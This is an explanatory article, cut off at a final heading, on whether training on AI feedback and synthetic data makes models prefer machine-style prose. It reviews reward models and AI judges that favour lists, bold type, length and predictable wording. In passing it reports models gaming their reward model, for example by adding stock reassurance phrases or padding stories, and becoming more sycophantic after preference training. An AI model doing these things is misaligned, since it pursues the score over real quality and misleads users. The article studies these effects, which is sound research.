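# Whether training on AI feedback and synthetic data entrenches a preference for machine style

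## How AI feedback and synthetic data enter training

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. To turn such programs into the first chat assistants, developers had people write example answers and judge which of two answers was better. Other language models now do much of both jobs. Synthetic data is the text that models write for training, and AI feedback is the judgments they make about answers.

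Prose from language models has a recognisable style. If models judge the answers from which later models learn, and those judgments favour machine-sounding prose, each new model might write more of it and favour it too when developers use that model as a judge. Entrenchment means that a preference lasts or grows across generations of models because earlier models' text or judgments pass it on. "Preference" here means a tendency in recorded choices and implies nothing about what a model feels or wants.

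### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Given a question, a base model may well continue with three more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant is called post-training. Most companies publish little about this work. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, provides the clearest view because it releases its data, code and intermediate models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) documents the institute's recipe for post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents a family of models that the institute built from scratch.

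Even a base model can be trained on machine-written text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces (the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before answering) in a late phase of Olmo 3's base training. A researcher who compares an assistant with such a base model to see what post-training added therefore lacks a purely human baseline.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which training adjusts the model to make example answers to prompts more probable. Another model can write those examples, so that the model being trained learns to imitate its text. Tülu 3 used 939,344 prompts at this stage. About 285,000, or 30 per cent, came from a procedure in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote problems and instructions and most of the answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. The procedure used about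 250,000 invented personas, such as a researcher who works on neural networks, to keep the results varied. Another 100,000 prompts came from logs of real users talking to GPT-4. The two collections that paid experts and volunteers had made for open-ended chat supplied 16,632 prompts, under 2 per cent of the total.

Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version of Olmo 3, was trained on 2,152,112 prompts during supervised fine-tuning. The team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1.

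A model that imitates another model's output can learn its habits along with its skills. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, notes that synthetic examples mentioning a date cutoff were associated with models that made up cutoff dates and opened their replies with "As an AI language model...". The developers noticed this during development, not in a controlled experiment, and filtered out those examples for two model sizes. Stock phrases like this can be found with a keyword search, but a preference for a certain sentence rhythm is much harder to detect and can't be filtered that way.

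After SFT, most recipes use preference training. The data consists of preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label the pairs and developers train a reward model on them, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one answer is preferred. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

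Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. It works on the probabilities that the assistant itself gives to the two answers, and training pushes up this margin:

margin = β · [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the initial model, and β is a constant that scales the difference. No term measures quality, so if the chosen answers are both more accurate and longer than the rejected ones, the model learns to give longer answers as well as more accurate ones.

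Other models can supply both the answers in a preference pair and the label that marks which is better. The Tülu 3 team built 354,192 preference instances from answers by its own partly trained model and by other models. A language-model judge, which Ettinger and colleagues identify as GPT-4o, provided the labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct into three groups. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those of 23 open models. For another 125,000, the team used no judge. It took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected answer from the 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, presuming that the larger model's answer was better. The last 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

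In both large groups, judges compare machine text with other machine text. A judge's preference for machine prose over human prose can therefore affect its choices only through differences in how strongly the machine answers show that style.

Length is one example of how such differences enter training. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 data, the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, by at least 538 tokens (word fragments) in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. The gap was similar in the pairs without a judge, at least 564 tokens in a fifth of them, because bigger models write more. The team capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, even though this lowered scores on some benchmarks, and found in its own informal trials that testers almost always preferred the terser model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*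 reports a similar effect for sycophancy. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. Removing the judge did not prevent this, since training on only the pairs without a judge left the rate higher than training on the GPT-judged pairs did.

Preference pairs can also improve a model when imitating the preferred answers alone does not. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a reasoning model to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used the same answers as the preferred side of DPO pairs, the score rose to 72.9. Machine-written text and machine judgments are therefore different training inputs, and an experiment on one cannot substitute for an experiment on the other.

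Reinforcement learning comes last in both recipes. Tülu 3 rewarded the model only for answers that a program could check, such as the solution to a maths problem, so prose style had little effect on the reward. Olmo 3 kept those checks and added a judge for general chat, Qwen3 32B, which scores each answer between 0 and 1, with or without a reference answer. Chat prompts made up 49,950 of the 171,950 used for Olmo 3 Instruct, or 29 per cent. The same Qwen model had written the preferred answer in many DPO pairs. If it gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, reinforcement learning would reward the style that DPO taught.

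The order of these steps is a convention. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the open model Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 that skipped SFT.

### Where AI feedback came from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. In place of those labels, they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution".

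The procedure in "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" has a writing stage and a judging stage. In the writing stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit harmful content. The researchers then instruct it to criticise and rewrite its answer four times, each time under a randomly drawn principle. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a base model on the rewritten answers. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest.

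In the judging half, this new model writes two answers, and a separate feedback model chooses between them in a multiple-choice question based on a principle, such as which answer is less harmful. The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the label, which preserves how close the choice was. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and then provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The first RLAIF system therefore still relied on people to decide what counted as helpful.

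Constitutional AI also provided an early example of AI feedback shaping style. When Bai and colleagues trained too long against the reward model, the assistant ended its replies to most of the hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This could have happened without any of the 16 principles requiring the phrase, because the reward model scored such language well and training pushed the assistant toward higher scores. Rewording the principles and averaging over several of them were among the remedies that seemed to help. One could read the episode as a failure of reward models in general, since those trained on human labels also break down when a model is optimized too hard against them.

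Constitutional AI left open whether machine labels do as well as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared the two in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations, using labels either from people or from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, they had the larger model judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a model that had only gone through SFT 71 per cent of the time, and the RLHF model's summaries 73 per cent of the time. For conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. When raters compared the RLAIF and RLHF models directly, they favoured neither. On harmlessness, 88 per cent of the RLAIF model's answers were harmless, against 76 per cent of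 the RLHF model's. The team estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

That result explains much of why the method spread. It is weaker evidence about style than it may seem, because two models can tie in overall preference and still word their answers differently. Lee and colleagues did find one stylistic change, which was that models trained on either kind of feedback wrote longer answers than the SFT model. The trained models were still preferred after a correction for length.

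The study also tested a variant called direct RLAIF, in which a model grades each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. The grade is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each, s = Σ i·P(i), rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For helpful conversation, the grader was the same checkpoint that training started from, and raters preferred the trained model to that checkpoint 66 per cent of the time. A model can thus improve by training on its own grades, at least for one round. The experiment was not designed to test whether the model would also drift towards a style of its own over many rounds.

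### How common the practice is

Documented open pipelines now normally use AI feedback and synthetic data. According to the publisher Manning's summary of the textbook's chapter on synthetic data, models write prompts and answers, supply labels and filter data at every stage, and imitation of stronger models has largely replaced human-written answers for instruction training. People are still important for work at the edge of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert dates the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models; Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough for the work.

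The proportions are unknown for the leading commercial models. Lambert confirms this for the balance between human and AI labels in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, so many newcomers use AI feedback because they have nothing else. Olmo 3 is not a reliable guide to what OpenAI or Google do, since their budgets for human labels run to millions of dollars.

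Human labels are not an unbiased baseline either, because people also reward length and certain kinds of formatting. Lambert counts these among the biases that pass easily into the finished model. Manning's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. If this is right, AI feedback may entrench a preference more readily, because the different quirks of a thousand annotators partly cancel out, while a single judge that labels 125,000 pairs repeats the same quirk throughout.

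### Machine style, and three things to keep apart

Machine style means the features of wording, syntax and layout that are measurably more frequent in model output than in comparable human writing. The writing must be comparable because a chatbot's bulleted reply will differ from a novel for reasons that have little to do with who wrote either. A feature can count as machine style whether it makes writing better or worse.

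Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, supply several features that a computer can count:

- Repetition, through measures of how often words and phrases recur.
- Templatedness, through recurring sequences of parts of speech. Two sentences can share a template without sharing a word, and earlier research found that models return again and again to favoured ones.
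- Verbosity, through the length of passages and sentences.
- Word complexity, through readability formulas such as the Gunning fog index and the Flesch–Kincaid grade level.

Each of these features can also be common in human prose. A feature counts as machine style only if it is more frequent in machine text than in matched human text, and these frequencies can change from one year's models to the next.

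Counting features of a text is safer than asking readers whether it sounds artificial. Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors mark "slop", meaning low-quality text that people associate with AI, in news articles and short answers. The editors highlighted many of the same passages, but they agreed on whether a whole text was slop about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa tends to be low when a label is relatively rare, as this one was, but a statistic that corrects for this was still no higher than 0.21.

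A model that writes in machine style does not necessarily prefer that style when it judges text. The frequencies just described show only how a model writes. Testing its preference requires giving it a human text and a machine text of equal quality and recording which it chooses. Treating evidence of how a model writes as evidence of what it prefers is a common mistake, perhaps because the two so often go together in people.

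Own-model preference is a still narrower tendency, in which a judge favours text by itself or its own model family beyond any preference it has for machine text in general. Suppose a judge from family A picks a machine text over an equally good human one 60 per cent of the time when family B wrote the machine text, and 68 per cent when family A did. An indifferent judge would pick it 50 per cent of the time, so ten percentage points of the excess are a preference for machine style and the other eight are own-model preference. An experiment whose machine texts all come from the judge itself cannot separate the two.

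### The entrenchment claim in four links

With these terms the worry can take a form that evidence could refute. It needs four things to be true.

1. Judges prefer machine style to human writing of equal quality.
2. Training on their verdicts makes models write more of it.
3. The same training makes the new model prefer the style when it judges.
4. Successors inherit that preference.

A judge's preference for machine-written text is evidence of bias only if the human-written text is of equal quality. In the Google study, human raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to those written by Reddit users 79 per cent of the time. A machine judge that chose them at the same rate would be agreeing with people, so that rate alone would not show bias.

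Training on verdicts is meant to change what the model writes, so the claim that it does is the least surprising part. It is much less certain that the training also changes how the model judges. DPO does build something like a judgment into the model, because the margin in the formula above ranks answers. But a developer who uses the model as a judge shows it two texts and asks in words which is better, rather than computing that margin. The model's answer may draw on other things it has learned.

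Real models inherit from more than one earlier model. Olmo 3 is named as the successor to OLMo 2, but much of its training text and many of the judgments used to train it came from GPT-4.1 and the Qwen models. It could have picked up a preference for machine style from any of these models, or from web text or human labels that share the bias.

A small calculation shows why this matters. It is the author's own illustration and comes from none of the works cited. Let s be a judge's excess preference for machine style in percentage points, so that a judge who picks the machine text 60 per cent of the time at equal quality has s = 10. Let g be the share of this excess that the next generation inherits, and c the amount that each generation learns afresh from other sources. Then

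s(next) = g·s + c

If 0 ≤ g < 1, the excess settles at c / (1 − g). It settles at 10 points when g = 0.5 and c = 5, and also when g = 0 and c = 10, although in the second case nothing passes from one generation to the next. Someone who measured a steady 10-point excess across successive models could not tell these two cases apart.

An intervention could. Suppose developers clean one generation's judgments until the excess is zero, and then go on training successors as before.

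| Generations after the cleaned one | Half inherited (g = 0.5, c = 5) | Nothing inherited (g = 0, c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 10 |

If half the excess is inherited, the preference returns gradually, and its distance from ten points halves with each generation. If each generation learns the preference afresh, it returns at once and in full, so persistence alone does not prove inheritance. Nor does a rise from 5 to 8.75 points over three models prove that the preference will keep growing, because g is well below 1 and the rise levels off at ten. In this arithmetic, the preference can grow without a ceiling only if g is at least 1 and there is some excess or fresh supply to start from. Even then, a real percentage cannot exceed 100.

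If g is large, correcting one generation of judges improves several later ones. If most of the preference comes from c, correcting the judges achieves little until someone finds the other source, which may be the web pages in the base model's training data or the annotators' own liking for long answers.

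## Reward models that score machine text above human text

The entrenchment claim assumes that judges prefer machine style to human writing of equal quality. Reward models are a natural place to look for this preference, because training pushes an assistant towards whatever they score highly. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024), an early paper on detecting machine-written text, found that an ordinary reward model could already detect it fairly well, because the model scored machine text higher than human text.

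The researchers' main reward model was a small one from the open-source project OpenAssistant, with 435 million parameters. It had been trained on Anthropic's human comparisons and a synthetic set of preference pairs. Without training it further, they used it to score stories that people posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and stories that GPT-4 wrote for the same benchmark. The score alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 92.8 per cent.

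AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn machine text scores higher than a randomly drawn human text. The curve plots the share of machine texts above each possible cut-off score against the share of human texts above it. A scorer that does not separate the groups gets 50 per cent, and one that ranks every machine text above every human text gets 100. AUROC does not measure the size of the score gaps, and the two texts drawn need not answer the same prompt.

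The unmodified reward model separated GPT-4's text from human text better in fiction than in the benchmark's other two categories, news articles and answers to biomedical questions. Its average for GPT-4 across all three was 79.0 per cent, which implies about 72 per cent for the other two. The three-category averages were 80.9 per cent for Llama 3 70B and 64.1 per cent for Google's Gemini Pro. With a cut-off that flagged 1 per cent of human texts, the scores identified only 16.7 per cent of GPT-4's. Three other reward models also scored stories by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus higher than human ones. Two of them were built on Google's Gemma, and the larger of these separated machine stories from human ones better.

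Lee, Tack and Shin then trained the OpenAssistant model to favour machine text. They used about 2,200 training samples in which a person and ChatGPT had answered the same question, and taught it to score ChatGPT's answer highest, a half-paraphrased version of the human answer next, and the original human answer lowest. Average AUROC for detecting GPT-4 text rose from 79.0 to 97.9 per cent. The resulting detector, ReMoDetect, reached 98.6 per cent on Claude 3 Opus, another company's model, although its training included no text by Claude. This suggests that the detector had learned features that machine texts share, not just those specific to ChatGPT.

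### What a high score can mean

Lee, Tack and Shin attribute the high scores to successful optimization. Assistants are trained to score well on estimates of what people prefer, so they end up scoring higher than human writers do. The researchers compare this to a Go program that trains to win and comes to beat human experts. On this account, a reward model need not be biased toward machine text to score it above human text.

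Text from a model that had never trained against such a scorer would help to separate the explanations. The study included such a model, a version of the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, and the scores identified its text with an AUROC between 94 and 99 per cent. But those scores came from the finished detector, which had been trained to favour ChatGPT's prose, so they do not show how an ordinary reward model would have scored the same text. The OLMo model could also have learned the favoured style by imitation.

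Optimization and a preference for machine style can both raise the scores of machine text. Suppose reward models favour bulleted lists, for whatever reason. Training against these models makes assistants write more lists than people do, so lists become part of machine style. A later reward model that also favours lists will favour machine style, even if it has never compared machine text with human text.

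The comparison did not control for quality. Nobody matched the Reddit stories with GPT-4 stories that readers thought equally good, so the GPT-4 stories may have scored higher because they were better.

### Newer reward models and human text

Later tests show that not all reward models score machine text above human text. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same OpenAssistant model on DetectRL, a benchmark of academic, news, creative and social-media writing, and obtained an AUROC of 73.1 per cent across these domains. Two newer reward models from the GRM series performed near chance. The one built on Gemma 2 reached 51.1 per cent, and the one built on Llama 3.2 reached 45.5 per cent, which means it ranked human text slightly higher. Results were similar when the machine text came from different language models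 or was disguised.

The machine texts in DetectRL come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2, all released in 2023 or earlier. Newer reward models may have been trained on comparisons in which text from such models usually lost to better text. If so, they could show no preference for the machine style of 2023 and still score the machine style of 2026 above human text.

Liu and colleagues also scored the texts in a second way, with the ratio that appears inside the DPO margin:

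r(y) = log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The "implicit reward" of a text y is high when post-training has made the text more likely, meaning that its probability under the instruction-tuned model, π, is high relative to its probability under the base model, π₀. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this measure identified machine prose almost perfectly, even from other model families, reaching 97.3 per cent across domains. The GRM reward model built on a Llama 3.2 of the same size reached 45.5 per cent. Post-training had clearly changed which texts the model would write, but a reward model from the same family did not rank texts the same way, so how a model writes can be a poor guide to how a related model scores.

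The best evidence that some recent reward models favour machine text comes from fiction. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,133 sets of four stories, in which the scorer has to pick the best one. The dedicated reward models tested were right between 14.9 and 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. *StoryAlign* also reports that existing reward models tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones. The low accuracy alone does not establish this, because only about 250 of the premises came with a human story and most of the choices were between machine-written stories. Four language models proposed most of the winners, which people then verified. If those four share a preference for machine prose and the verification did not catch it, the benchmark understates the reward models' bias towards machine text.

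The same team also trained a reward model to prefer good human stories to machine ones. Training converged quickly, but the model performed poorly. The team attributes this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of text. Presumably the model could learn to recognise who had written a story without learning what made it good. To avoid this, the team had two language models continue the same story, showed only one of them the human author's continuation, and marked that model's version as the better. A reward model trained on these pairs and other data reached 75.0 per cent accuracy, against 66.3 per cent for GPT-4o, the best existing scorer.

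Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, likewise trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories with human preference labels. These models agreed with people on 78 per cent of new pairs, five percentage points more than the best general model they prompted to judge. Reward models can therefore learn something about literary preference from people's choices between stories. Prompted judges can favour machine text more strongly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such judge scored machine stories far above human stories, although readers found them about equally good.

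### How labels based on quality can teach a preference for style

A reward model can learn to favour a style even when the people who labelled its data paid no attention to it. The reason lies in the formula of the Bradley–Terry model, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a text that scores ln 3 (about 1.10) higher than the other has a 75 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all pairs.

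The following numbers are invented for illustration. Annotators label pairs by quality alone. In 60 pairs exactly one answer has a certain style, say bulleted lists, and in 45 of those pairs it happens to be the better answer, perhaps because stronger models use more lists. Now take a reward model whose only input is whether an answer has the style. It adds w points if so, and the probability it gives to the styled answer is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w)). Training maximises

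45 · ln p + 15 · ln(1 − p)

The maximum is at p = 45/60 = 0.75, so exp(w) = 3 and w = ln 3. If the reward model's choices follow its probabilities, it picks the styled answer 75 per cent of the time. Pairs in which both answers have the style, or neither does, do not affect w because the two answers do not differ in style.

Developers often keep whichever answer has the higher score. With this reward model, they would keep the styled answer in all 60 pairs, although it is better in only 45 (75 per cent) and worse in the other 15.

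A reward model that can also measure quality relies less on style. Say that styled answers are on average 2 points better on a ten-point scale, and let λ be the reliability of the measurement, meaning the share of the variation in measured gaps that reflects real ones. The best linear estimate of the true gap between a styled and an unstyled answer is then

estimated gap = λ · (measured gap) + (1 − λ) · 2

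When two answers measure as equally good, the estimate still puts the styled one ahead, by 1 point with λ = 0.5 and by 0.2 with λ = 0.9. With a perfect measurement the lead disappears, because style is only a stand-in for quality and adds nothing once the quality is known. Until then, the styled answer keeps winning ties, but better measurement reduces how much real quality the style can outweigh.

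By this reasoning, the bias should be strongest where quality is hardest to measure. Consistent with this, ReMoDetect's reward model distinguished GPT-4's stories from human ones far better than it distinguished GPT-4's news and biomedical text from human text. Lee, Tack and Shin suggest instead that alignment training may focus more on everyday writing than on expert writing. Both explanations fit their data.

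### Isolating single features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models' scores change when one feature of an answer changes and the rest stays nearly the same. It covered five features common in machine answers: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that traces of rewriting would not decide the outcome. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference.

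Four reward models trained on Skywork, an open preference dataset, scored the structured version higher 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time. Across the five features, their scores conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. Random choice would conflict in 50 per cent, so the models did only modestly better than chance on these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the conflict rate exceeded 50 per cent.

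The 89.5 per cent preference for structured versions was close to the human preference, and structure produced the least conflict of the five features, at 12.6 per cent. Model and human preferences differed most over answers that replaced a few specific claims with many vague ones, or plain words with technical ones. The percentages count only which version scored higher, not by how much, so they cannot show whether a list would outweigh a factual error. GPT-4o wrote both versions, so the experiment measures a preference for particular machine habits within machine text.

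To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer had a structured format, it was the chosen one 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. These imbalances are much milder than those in the reward models' behaviour, as the Bradley–Terry example would predict. A list is usually one of many differences between two answers, but when they differ in little else, even a small weight on lists is enough to determine which answer scores higher.

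To correct this, the researchers added training data. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the label, which gave the reward model examples in which the answer with the feature lost. In the invented example above, 30 such pairs would bring the styled answer's record to 45 wins and 45 losses and reduce its weight to ln 1, or zero. Another 30 would make the weight negative.

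After the correction, the reward models' conflict with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and the average over all five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. But conflict rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these rises overcorrections, because the original models had given structure about as much weight as people did and sycophancy somewhat less. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The method lowers the weight on a feature whether or not that weight was too high, so developers need human judgments of each feature in isolation before they use the method.

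### Lists, bold type and emojis

The effect of formatting is easier to isolate than that of vagueness, because researchers can remove bold type without changing any words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained a given format, removed it, and had several preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. A model with no bias for or against the format would choose the formatted version half the time.

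| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic (writes its verdict as text) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities separately) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX (Bradley–Terry reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX with further training against bias) | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward after DPO) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

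Most of these models score bold type higher, but they differ on emojis, which FsfairX penalises heavily. They therefore don't all favour every feature of machine style, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of the differences matched imbalances in each model's training data. Removing some biases can also make others worse. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases, yet its preference for lists is 84 per cent, up from 68.5 per cent in FsfairX.

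A further experiment shows how little data can teach a reward model to favour formatting. The researchers began with about 71,600 preference pairs, deleted every example with bold type or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored answers with bold type higher 57.5 per cent of the time and answers with lists higher 51 per cent of the time. They then added pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted answer marked as better. Adding roughly 500 bold-type pairs, or 0.7 per cent, raised the figure for bold type to 88 per cent, and the same share of list pairs raised the figure for lists to 77.5 per cent. Pairs from real use would rarely differ only in format.

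Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers, then trained Llama 3 8B on those pairs with DPO. The model already used lists and bold type often, and after training it used them more. This is direct evidence that a reward model's bias reaches the writing of the model trained on its choices. Formatting is especially susceptible because adding a list is easier than improving an answer.

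The problem persisted after these experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that adds written penalties to a preference reward model during training. One penalty for creative writing, added at step 25, targeted stories of well over 2,000 words with needless scenes and epilogues. According to its description, competing stories that scored lower were more focused. Another, added at step 85, targeted stories that invent a whole society as an allegory for a single emotional lesson. A keyword filter or length limit would catch the padding but not the allegory.

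### Whether people are the source

People share some of these preferences. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, 38.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained lists, against 31.7 per cent of the others. For bold type the shares were 7.6 and 4.5 per cent. In a separate set of comparisons judged by GPT-4, 42.8 per cent of the preferred answers used bold type, against 16.8 per cent of the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has the stronger bias. However, the Arena users and GPT-4 judged different answers, and if better models also format more, part of each gap reflects quality.

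The isolated pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* control for that. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model trained on Skywork, so people on the whole mildly disliked what the reward model liked. Structure was the exception, and people liked it even more clearly in the isolated pairs than in the training data. Jargon had a slight advantage in the training data but did worse with people once nothing else distinguished the answers. We would expect this if annotators had been choosing good answers that happened to contain technical terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that a feature is more noticeable when isolated. The people who judged the isolated pairs were also not those who had labelled the training data.

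Annotators might also favour typical wording because familiar phrases are easy to read. Testing this would require pairs of texts that are equal in quality but differ in how predictable their wording is, and none of the five features measures predictability.

What could remove the bias depends on its source. If people like lists, every reward model can learn that preference from new human labels, so it belongs to c, the part learned afresh, in the formula s(next) = g·s + c. A reward model's preference for jargon is less in line with what people want, and its disagreement with them fell by about 17 points once the training data included pairs in which jargon lost.

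## Language-model judges compared with expert readers

Developers who don't want to train a reward model can prompt a general language model to choose the better of two texts. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on academic papers. They removed one section from a published computer-science paper (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and had a model write a replacement of about the same length, using the rest of the paper. A judge was then given the paper with both versions and chose the better one.

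Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges. They judged every pair in both orders, without being told which version was the original. They chose the model-written section over the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

When the judges instead scored each version against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, the model's section scored higher every time. This is largely because the researchers' basic instruction when requesting the rubrics was to name the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section of the paper must convey, so the rubrics became checklists of content. A conclusion that restated half the paper did well on such a checklist, while the authors' own conclusion lost points for details they had left out on purpose. The unanimous result therefore reflects coverage at least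 as much as prose, and the pairwise choices do not separate the two either.

Li and colleagues expect training on such verdicts to produce more of the same writing. In their reinforcement learning, a model writes 16 versions of a section, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If a selective, human-like version scores 3 and a miniature of the whole paper scores 8, the model learns to write miniatures. They argue that earlier training does little to prevent this, because a base model learns to continue text at whatever level it finds, from novice forum posts to expert prose. They did not test this prediction by training a model on the unfavourable verdicts.

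### Whether the machine text is simply better

The prediction also assumes that the published sections are better written, but Li and colleagues had no readers compare them with the models' versions. Perhaps Opus 4.8 writes better abstracts than most computer scientists do. If so, the judges' verdicts are right, and training on them would improve a model's prose. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, rather than people, rated the writing in 400 papers, and the researchers used the top 13 to develop and test the rubrics.

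Answering this objection requires human ratings of both kinds of text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* provides them for 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 stories by five recent models. Readers and a judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who wrote them. The table gives average scores for five of these qualities.

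| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge gave both machine and human stories higher scores than the readers did. It gave every machine story full marks on six of the eleven qualities, including creativity, while its scores for human stories were lower and more varied. The difference between machine and human stories was statistically significant for all eleven qualities in the judge's scores, but for only two in the readers' scores, authenticity and elaboration, both of which favoured the machine stories.

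The study calls the judge's pattern self-preference, but Meta made the judge, while OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Anthropic and Google made the models that wrote the stories. The study therefore found a preference for machine text in general rather than for the judge's own output. The judge cannot have been rewarding known machine authorship, because the stories carried no labels, and other experiments have found that judges favour text labelled as human.

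These results weaken the objection from quality but don't rule it out. Readers rated the machine stories higher on average on ten of the eleven qualities, and with about two ratings per story, the study could easily have missed modest differences. Most of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones, which may have made their wording more like a machine's.

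The judge also tended to give higher ratings to stories with more predictable wording, most clearly for novelty and originality. Predictability was measured by perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is, on average, to a language model; lower perplexity means more predictable text. A similar pattern appeared among the human stories alone, so the difference between human and machine text does not fully explain it. Readers' ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, with a correlation no stronger than −0.23, so people may share the judge's preference for predictable text, but much more weakly.

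### Noise and bias

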